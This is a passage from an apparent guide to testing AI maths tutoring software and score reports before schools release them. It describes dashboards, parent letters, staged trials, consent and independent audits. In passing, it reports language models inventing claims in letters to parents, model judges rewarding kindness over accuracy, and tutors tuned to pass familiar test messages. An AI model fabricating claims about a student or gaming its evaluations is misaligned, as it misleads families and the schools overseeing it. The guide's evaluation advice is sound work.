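A dashboard is a screen that summarises students' results and updates as they work. Mastery dashboards often show a green tick for each skill the package judges a student has learned. If the package moves 13% of students on too early, as in the earlier example with an easily guessed set of questions, about four ticks in a column of 30 will be wrong. The ticks all look the same, so the teacher can't tell which ones to check.

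A more useful entry would be "5 of the last 6 right, last practised 12 March", with a mark beside decisions based on only a few answers. The dashboard should also show learning separately from activity, because a student can spend 40 minutes on fractions without improving. More detail isn't always better, though. In the study by Khalid and colleagues, teachers sometimes stopped practice too early when they had a graph of mastery estimates.

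Dashboards also have to do the arithmetic for teachers. *Interpreting Reports From Universal Screeners* (Shivraj and Ketterlin-Geller, 2019) cites US government research in which teachers could read a value from a graph but struggled with two-step tasks, such as reading values and comparing them. To work out whether a student needs a closer look, a teacher has to find the student's score, find the cutoff, subtract one from the other and compare the result with the standard error. Software can do all four steps and give the teacher a list of students who need a closer look.

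Training alone probably won't fix a poor display. In a survey covering 1,039 American school districts, about 48% of teachers said they needed more support in interpreting test data. Jenny Rankin's dissertation research found that teachers without help misinterpreted results 48% of the time, according to School Wise Press' *High rate of errors of interpretation when teachers are left alone*. School Wise Press is a vendor with an interest in the problem, and the rate would depend on the reports and questions Rankin used.

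### Explaining why students got different questions

Parents may worry that the software gave their child easier questions because the school expects less of that child. The report should explain that the software chose the questions based on the student's answers. If the test starts from last year's score, the wording must change to reflect that.

A comparison with the high jump helps explain adaptive test scores. Officials raise the bar when an athlete clears it, and the result is the height reached, not the share of jumps cleared. Hawaii and Virginia have used cartoons and analogies, including the high jump, in videos about growth scores.

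Percentage correct is misleading on an adaptive test. A student who scores 450 and a student who scores 550 will each typically get 10 of 20 questions right, but the second student's questions were much harder. The report can leave out the percentage, but students will often count their own right answers and tell their parents. The report should therefore explain, in one sentence, that most students get about half the questions right and that this isn't a mark.

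Example questions can help explain a score, and a parent can learn more from three of them than from a percentile. Zenisky and colleagues describe how tests use questions to illustrate points on a score scale. For example, "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" is at 500 on the package's scale, and a student who scores 550 would solve it about 77% of the time.

### Reports written by language models

A language model can turn a score and a practice record into a friendly letter in seconds, but it can also add things that aren't in the record. If a student missed three geometry questions, the model might write that she "rushes her work" even though the record doesn't show why she missed them, and a parent could punish her for rushing.

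Small error rates add up over a report. Suppose each report contains 12 statements about the student and each has a 1% chance of being invented. About 11% of reports would then contain an invented statement, so in a year group of 200, about 23 families would receive one.

According to Zenisky and colleagues, the *Standards* call for evidence that automatically generated interpretations are valid. For the maths package, ordinary code should insert every number, date and group name, and the model should only write the sentences around them. A program can then check each number in the text against the record. People have to check the other claims in a sample of reports, marking each claim as supported by, contradicted by or missing from the record. Statements about effort, attitude, home life or learning difficulties should count as failures, because the package doesn't measure those things.

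The sample should include records with missing or unreliable scores. If a student has no earlier score, the letter shouldn't mention progress. If the software detected many rapid guesses, the letter should tell the family that the student needs to take the test again. The tester should also generate ten letters from the same record and check that all ten would lead a family to the same decision. Kannan and colleagues could test two fixed notes on parents, but a developer can't do that with a letter whose wording changes for every student. A vendor that can't keep the meaning stable should use fixed paragraphs.

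A letter that opens with three sentences of praise may leave a parent unaware that the school plans to move the child to an easier course. The tester should ask parents what they think the school has decided, because they can like a letter and still misunderstand it. The tester should also rerun each record with different names and backgrounds, since such descriptions changed the models' feedback in the study by Tan and colleagues. A second language model shouldn't be the only judge of tone, because the model judges in the tutor tests often failed to notice when a reply was less accurate for the sake of kindness.

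Translated reports need their own test because a translator, human or machine, can turn "may move to another group" into "will move". In languages such as Polish, past-tense verbs depend on the student's gender, so a model must guess if it doesn't know the gender. A bilingual reader should compare the translation with the student's record as well as the English version, because an accurate translation will repeat any invented claim in the English. Parents who read that language should then answer the same comprehension questions as everyone else.

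### Interviews, a pass mark and a retest

The tester first lists what each group of readers should understand and do, then interviews a few people from each group, asking them to think aloud as they read. Goffin, Janssen and Vanhoof (2023), in *Principals' and Teachers' Comprehension of School Performance Feedback Reports*, used this method with 23 Flemish primary-school teachers and principals. They found misconceptions when the participants explained real feedback from a national assessment. For the maths package, eight to ten interviews per group would probably find the most common problems but couldn't measure how common each one is.

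The next stage uses more people and questions with a pass mark. The questions for parents might be:

- Has Mia improved since last term? (The scores can't tell us.)
- Has the school decided which maths group she will join, and who decides?
- Does getting 10 out of 20 mean that she did badly?
- What would you do if you thought the result was wrong?

Each question needs to be multiple choice with a "can't tell" option, because half of the confused parents would pass a yes-or-no question by guessing. The developer might require 80% of parents to get each question right. In a sample of 100, about 87 have to answer correctly for the developer to be confident that at least 80% of all parents would. The sample should include parents who left school early and parents who are learning English, with separate results for each group, because one group may be unable to use the report even when the average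 is good.

Teachers also need a decision test. The tester can give them reports on ten made-up students and ask which students need a closer look before the school sets groups. The tester knows the right answers, having chosen the scores.

If too few people answer a question correctly, the developer changes the report and tests it on new people, since the first group has already learned from the questions. Van der Kleij and Eggen, in *Interpretation of the score reports from the Computer Program LOVS*, studied how Dutch teachers and principals read reports from a pupil-monitoring system, and found many obstacles to understanding them. In a follow-up, *Towards valid score reports in the Computer Program LOVS* (2014), van der Kleij, Eggen and Engelen redesigned the reports to support correct interpretation. To test whether a new version is better than the old one, the developer can randomly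 assign parents to one or the other. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% correct takes about 80 parents per version.

Parents' preferences shouldn't decide whether a report passes. About two thirds of the parents in the experiment by Kannan and colleagues preferred the detailed note, but they didn't understand it significantly better than the short one. If two versions pass, the school can choose the one parents prefer.

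### Two reports for the same student

Mia scored 472 last term and 492 this term. She got 10 of 20 questions right, including 2 of 5 in geometry. In the plan from the claims table, teachers decide the group of every student who scores between 475 and 525. A poor report to her parents might read:

> Mia scored 492 (50% correct, 44th percentile, SEM 18.5). Excellent progress: up 20 points! Mia is weak in geometry because she rushes her work. Recommended course: Foundation.

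Every number is accurate, but a parent could reasonably conclude that Mia answered badly, improved a lot and has already lost her place in the harder course. The geometry claim rests on five questions, and the comment about rushing rests on nothing. A better report might read:

> Mia scored 492 on this term's computer maths test. Scores vary from day to day, and hers could easily have been 25 points higher or lower. She scored 472 last term, but the difference is too small to tell us whether she has improved. Software marked the test and chose each question based on Mia's earlier answers, so her classmates had different questions. She got 10 out of 20 right, but most students get about half right whatever their level, so this doesn't show her level. We have not chosen Mia's maths group yet. Her score is close to the dividing line of 500, so her teacher, Ms Khan, will look at her classwork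 and decide by 25 September. When she practises fractions, Mia often adds the bottom numbers as well as the top ones. You can help by asking her to explain why 1/2 + 1/4 is 3/4. A language model helped to write this letter, and Ms Khan checked it. If you think the score or the group is wrong, you can contact Ms Khan at any time. She can go through Mia's answers with you, correct the marking or arrange another test. If you still disagree, a different teacher will review the decision.

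## Trials with students, release and re-testing

The letter about Mia promises that her teacher will look at her classwork by 25 September. A simulation can't show whether the school's teachers have time to do that for all 70 or so students near the dividing line, whether students will open the chat tutor when they are stuck, or whether those who do can add fractions without it a month later. Only a trial with real students can answer these questions, and it can harm those students while the developer is still finding out. The developer should therefore introduce the package to students in stages, and decide beforehand what has to be true to start each stage and what would stop it.

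### Five stages

| Stage | What reaches students | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Test questions, but no scores, groups or tutor replies | Simulations, item checks and conversation tests meet their pass marks, and the data agreement is in force | Student data goes to anyone the agreement doesn't name |
| Adult-approved replies | Tutor replies that a trained adult has read | Teachers find no harmful reply in the silent trial | A harmful reply gets past an adult |
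| Small supervised use | The whole package, in two classes with a teacher present | Adults change fewer than 1 reply in 10 for two weeks | The tutor mishandles a student's distress, or an alert doesn't arrive |
| Randomised trial | The whole package, for students chosen by lottery | Most students use it for the planned time | A mid-trial test without the tutor shows a clear loss |
| Wider release | The parts that passed, a few schools at a time | The results meet the claims table | Failures rise above the pass marks |

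The limits are examples for the invented package. The head teacher should be able to stop any stage without the vendor's agreement. The adaptive test generates no text, so it can go straight from the silent trial to supervised use.

### Consent and data protection

Even a silent trial sends children's work to the developer, and perhaps to the company that runs the language model. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* (2026), a summary for American school leaders, recommends data agreements and staff training on personal information before schools use any AI tutoring tool. The agreement for the maths package should name everyone who receives the data, forbid the model's provider to train on it, and set a date for deleting it. The school can replace names with codes, but students will still type their own and their friends' names into the chat. UK and EU law requires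 a written risk assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk, and a new AI product for children will usually need one.

Consent to take part in research is separate from legal permission to handle data. A state school in England normally handles pupils' data as part of its public duties, so it doesn't ask parents to agree to each piece of software. But a randomised trial decides by lottery what students receive, so families should be able to refuse. Students who refuse need an equally good lesson so they don't lose out. In the United States, online services generally need a parent's consent to collect personal information from children under 13, including the package's youngest users. Schools often give that consent on parents' behalf.

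People can consent properly only if they know what they are talking to. Every student and tutor in the UK trial of Google's LearnLM model gave informed consent, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. But Oreopoulos and Low (2026) write in *One Click Away* that the platform presented the tutor to students as human. The maths package should tell students that software writes the replies and that an adult may read the conversation, because either fact could change what a worried child types.

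### The silent trial

In the silent trial, students take the adaptive test, but teachers set the maths groups in the usual way without seeing the scores. The developer then compares the software's placements with those from a longer test. Under the claims table, the software alone may misplace at most 2% of students, and one school has too few students to check that. If the software misplaces 6 students out of 600, the true rate could still be almost 2%, so the trial needs at least three year groups of 200. The longer test also misplaces some students, so teachers should look at the work of every student whom the two tests place differently.

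The developer can test the tutor on questions that students have asked during ordinary lessons, with teachers marking its replies and no student seeing them. These questions include misspellings, incomplete questions and confusions that testers didn't think of. This method can't test a conversation beyond the tutor's first reply, because students don't see that reply and so can't respond to it.

### Replies that an adult approves

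The LearnLM trial is the best-documented example of the next stage, testing with students. Google and Eedi ran it on Eedi's maths platform in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The platform randomly assigned students to receive either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor when they got the first question of a unit wrong. It then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A team of 17 human tutors reviewed every message LearnLM drafted, and approved, edited or replaced it.

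| Share of students who answered correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with an approving tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one further try on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because students answered that question without help. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so LearnLM may have been slightly worse. The next unit came soon after the chat, so the trial doesn't show what students remembered in September.

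Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They later reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found five factual errors and no harmful content. The trial team reports an error rate of 0.1%, which is the five errors divided by all 3,617 drafts. But the review covered only the changed drafts, so the count misses any error that a tutor approved by mistake.

The results reflect the work of both LearnLM and the tutors who edited its messages, so a school can't use this trial as evidence for letting the model talk to students unsupervised. Without the tutors, a student who received ten replies would have seen two or three that an expert wanted to change. About 44% of the tutors' changes adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had lost patience.

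Adults can't approve every reply for long, because a year group of 200 would mean about 1,800 hours of reading a year. Tired adults also start approving whatever they see. The developer can measure this by adding deliberately wrong replies to the queue and counting how many the adults approve, while software blocks those replies from reaching students.

Some schools may prefer to keep an adult involved permanently rather than let an AI tutor work independently. *Research Notes* describes a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests three replies that a human tutor can choose from, edit or regenerate. Among 1,000 American primary-school students, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to nine points more likely if their tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings.

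### Whether students use it

Once adults rarely need to change a draft, two classes can use the tutor directly while a teacher watches. The teacher can see things that logs don't record, such as a student copying replies into the exercise box or giving up. This stage also tests whether students use the package at all.

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American primary-school students. Some students worked alone, and others had a human helper who encouraged them but didn't teach. Among those working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never logged in, although they were supposed to have time set aside for it. Average use was about 2 minutes a week in one district and 5 in the other, while the vendor says students typically begin to benefit at 30. A helper added one minute a week in the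 first district and about four in the second, and reading scores didn't improve. The students who never logged in were more likely to have low scores and to receive special education, so the tool didn't reach many of the children it was meant to help.

Compulsory sessions get students to log in, but not necessarily to talk to the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the American non-profit Khan Academy, in daily remedial maths sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Although 96% of students tried it, the typical student did not use it on two out of three practice days, and sent it no messages in 83% of the sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but the message records showed no detectable change in use.

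How teachers use a product can matter as much as its design. Eedi compares two trials of its platform, one successful and one failed. In the successful trial, teachers used the results in lessons, for example by starting the next day with the homework question students did worst on. In the failed trial, only 33% of teachers used the platform in class.

Low use also makes a trial harder to interpret. If 47% of students never log in and the others gain 0.2 standard deviations, the average gain across all students is about 0.11. A trial designed to detect 0.2 would probably miss it. The developer should fix low use before paying for a large trial, or design the trial to detect the smaller gain.

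### Why practice scores can rise while exam scores fall

A student's score when practicing with a tutor reflects both her own skill and the tutor's help. Suppose she can do 10 of 20 fraction exercises alone, and the tutor helps her with a missing step on 8 more, so her practice record shows 18 right. If the tutor's hints helped her work out those steps, she might get 14 right on a later test without the tutor. If she copied the steps, she might still get 10, while a classmate who struggled through all 20 exercises alone might have improved to 12.

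In the GPT-4 trial described in the section on tutor replies, students with unrestricted access did better in practice but worse in the exam. Stanford University's November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues reports similar results. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better essays with it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote one without AI.

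But Walker and colleagues also cite studies in which American college students used general chatbots to learn unfamiliar material and then did better on tests taken without AI. The effect may depend on whether students use the tool to understand the work or to produce it, though the reviewers say the evidence doesn't yet prove this.

The review covers 52 papers with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in March. The 32 new ones came from a pool of 868 papers, most of which couldn't show cause and effect. AI looks better for learning when students use it to understand new material, but even then it doesn't consistently improve results. Students often report a better experience even when they learn no more, so a satisfaction survey can't replace a test. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and only five of the 28 new papers on student tools come from American schools. Some gains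 lasted three days to a week, and the papers don't yet show whether any last longer.

For the maths package, the main result of a trial should therefore be students' scores on a test they take without the tutor, at least two weeks after they finish practising. Practice scores are still worth recording, because a large rise in them with no rise in the later test scores suggests that students are relying on the tutor to solve the problems.

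### Designing a randomised trial

A trial of the chat tutor needs three groups: students with the whole package, students with the package but no tutor, and students with ordinary lessons. Without the group that has no tutor, a gain could come from either the tutor or the extra practice. The analysis should compare everyone assigned to each group, including students who never logged in, because leaving them out would compare keen students with everyone else.

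Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study in which 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, an AI maths tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. Half the students used it that much, an unusually high share for school software. But students who practise more may be more motivated, and the study can't separate the effect of motivation from that of the tutor.

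One school has too few students to run a convincing trial by itself. If an earlier test explains half the variation in scores, a trial with 100 students in each of two groups can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 students in total. If researchers assign whole classes of 25 instead of individual students, to prevent sharing of the software, and a tenth of the remaining variation lies between classes, the total rises to about 5,300.

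### What the trials have found

*Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Maths-Whizz, a programme that adapts maths activities to each pupil, so it resembles the package's skill practice more than its chat tutor. The trial included 63 English primary schools and 10,369 pupils aged 6 to 10. Each school gave the programme to some year groups and not others, and the year groups that received it in one set of schools went without it in the other. Pupils assigned to the programme made one extra month's progress in maths on average, and those eligible for free school meals made two. Pupils used it for an average of 32 minutes a week, according to the Education Endowment Foundation, which paid for the trial, although the trial's developers had encouraged 45 to 60. They used it in addition to normal maths lessons, so some of the gain may come from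 doing more maths.

Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which year groups in each Tennessee school would use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, and followed them for two years. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons. Students assigned to the programme gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year, rising to 0.08 in the second year. A full year of active participation would have given about 0.14. These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, and no group used Khan Academy without the tutor, so the trial can't show that the tutor added anything. Many of the comparison classes also used other maths software. But the programme cost about $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

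In 2026 Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial of supervised AI tutoring. Its public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), planned for 1,200 students in 10 UK schools, and Eedi's *Launched* gives the final number as 1,525. Each student stays in one of four groups: pre-written content, a supervised AI tutor, a supervised AI tutor that also knows the student's history, or a human tutor. The main outcome is a standardised maths test made by another company, which fixes the biggest weakness of the 2025 trial. By Eedi's own calculation, the planned trial had only a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI versions, and it would probably miss an effect as small as Khanmigo's. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, too late for the Stanford review, which stops at the end of June.

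On 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* announced a study that found that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human teaching. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) contrasted the finding with the British government's plan to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged students. According to *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报, researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one English college to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features turned off. The students then worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. Both the AI tutor and the teachers gave hints instead of answers.

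Students with a teacher solved the most problems. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with a teacher. After the task, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search group. With 154 completed questionnaires, those percentages fit 10 of 52, 3 of 52 and 16 of 50 students, a difference of seven students between the AI and teacher groups.

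This doesn't contradict the LearnLM trial, because the Cambridge students were older, worked on harder problems and used a different tutor, with no adult correcting its messages. LearnLM was also compared with human tutors who typed in a chat window, which may be a weaker form of human teaching. Neither trial followed students for long enough to show which kind of help has lasting effects. For the maths package, the Cambridge result is a reason not to replace a teacher's time with the tutor, but it is little evidence of whether the tutor is better than no help.

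### A failure that a trial caught

The University of Maryland planned to give an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students, but the provost first asked the researcher Jing Liu to study it. In autumn 2025, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. Barshay reports that the assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades.

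The trial included only 30 professors, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But reviewing the assistant's replies might never have revealed the harm, because a reply can be accurate and polite and still give a student a reason to skip the reading. The university discovered the problem in 15 professors' classes instead of across the whole student body. If it had released the assistant to everyone, it would have had no comparison group, and staff could have blamed lower grades on a weaker intake or a harder exam.

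### The release decision for the maths package

The school and the developer now put the results beside the claims table. These results are invented.

| Use | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test score sets the maths group | The software alone misplaces 6 of 600 students, but nobody knows yet whether students near the line do better in the course they got | Teachers decide every group this year, using the score as one piece of evidence |
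| Test score sets the starting skill | 84% of students get between half and nine tenths of their first 20 exercises right (pass mark 80%) | Release |
| Practice record picks the next exercise | Predictions beat the average success rate for every skill | Release |
| Practice record triggers a mastery decision | 58% of students keep the skill for two weeks (pass mark 65%, which the pilot set after allowing for forgetting) | Ask two more questions before moving a student on, then test again |
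| Chat tutor explains a step | One maths error in 300 replies (pass mark none) | Keep it off, and show hints that teachers wrote |

The vendor will probably say that one error in 300 is bad luck, and it could be right. If LearnLM's true error rate were 5 in 3,617, it would fail this test about a third of the time. But the vendor shouldn't keep repeating the test until a sample is clean. A tutor that makes a maths error in 1% of its replies has about a 5% chance of passing with one sample of 300, and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three samples.

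A larger sample would separate good tutors from bad ones more fairly. If the rule allowed at most two errors in 1,000 new replies, a tutor with LearnLM's error rate would pass about 84% of the time, and one with a 1% rate would almost never pass. Before anyone collects the new replies, the school has to agree to the rule, and the developer should correct the error and find out whether similar questions produce it.

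The claims table also needs a row, missing from the original, stating that students who had the tutor should do no worse on a later test taken without it than students who had only the practice software. Even if the tutor passes its maths check, it should stay in trials until there is a result for that row.

Releasing some parts and not others works only if the vendor can turn each one off for a single school. The parts also affect one another. Without the chat tutor, students have no replies to copy, so the mastery decisions may look better than they would with it. The developer should repeat the two-week check when it turns the tutor on.

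### What reopens testing

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A new language model or new instructions | All the conversation tests, then a short period of adult-approved replies |
| New items | Review, calibration and fairness checks on those items, and a simulation with the whole bank |
| Items or students drift | The check that found the drift, and a comparison with an outside test |
| A new age group | Calibration, reading level, distress cases and supervised use with students of that age |
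| A new use | A new row in the claims table, and every check that row needs |

Models change faster than trials finish. When the LearnLM team published its results, it advised anyone repeating the study to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. Khan Academy redesigned its tutor after the Tennessee trial ended, so that trial also tested a version that students may no longer see. When the vendor notifies the school of changes, as the contract requires, it should name the exact model version.

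Changing a tutor's instructions can matter even if the model stays the same. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two tutors in a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Both used GPT-4, but the 2025 version was instructed to identify a likely misconception before replying. Ratings of teaching quality changed by a few points at most, while the share of the tutor's sentences that influenced a student's next attempt rose by 9 to 21 points on every assignment. Someone reading only the replies would have missed this increase. Different students took the course each year, so the new instructions may not explain the whole difference.

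To compare two versions of the tutor, the developer should send both the same test messages. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3% takes about 770 replies from each version. Some of the messages should be new each time, because a tutor tuned on the old ones will pass them without improving elsewhere.

Items drift when they become easier or harder than they were at calibration. Suppose average students used to get "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" right half the time, and this term 60% of 500 such students do. Chance would usually move that figure by only about two percentage points, so the item has become easier by about 0.34 on the ability scale, perhaps because someone posted the answer online. If every item became easier by that much, the software would report that the whole year group had gained 17 points, and the school couldn't detect the error from the software's data alone. It can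 catch the error by comparing scores with an outside test, or with a few items that it keeps secret and gives on paper once a year.

Students' behaviour can also change while the software stays the same. Walker and colleagues describe a study of an adaptive maths platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, students spent less time on text practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on text problems in supervised tests. A vendor that looked only at practice answers could have mistaken the faster work for progress. The maths package should therefore compare practice results with supervised results every term, separately for questions that students can and can't paste into a chatbot.

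A new use can be the hardest change to notice because it doesn't require a software update. Once a term, the school should ask teachers what they use each score for and compare their answers with the claims table.

### Who should audit

The vendor can test fastest, because it has the logs and can run thousands of cases overnight, but it has a reason to stop testing when the results look good. Published research isn't a safe substitute for an audit. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 studies that each combine earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

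The Maths-Whizz trial separates the roles better. The vendor supplied the product, the Education Endowment Foundation funded the trial, and the National Foundation for Educational Research measured the results. The funder recommends only about 10% of the programmes it evaluates, so its recommendations are informative. In the United States, the non-profit Accelerate commissioned independent evaluations of classroom AI tools in 2025–26. *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) says Accelerate will publish a summary of every study, including disappointing ones. This matters because a school that sees only the successes can't tell how many products failed.

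The drawback is that such trials are slow. The Tennessee trial took two school years, and a vendor may replace its language model several times in that period. An independent trial for every update would leave schools either waiting or using untested versions. For the maths package, the vendor could run the routine tests after each change, and an outside auditor could repeat a sample of them with messages the vendor has never seen. Questions that take longer to answer, such as whether students learn more and whether the placements help them, need an independent trial, which several schools can share. The contract should let the auditor publish whatever it finds, after the vendor has had a chance to correct factual mistakes.
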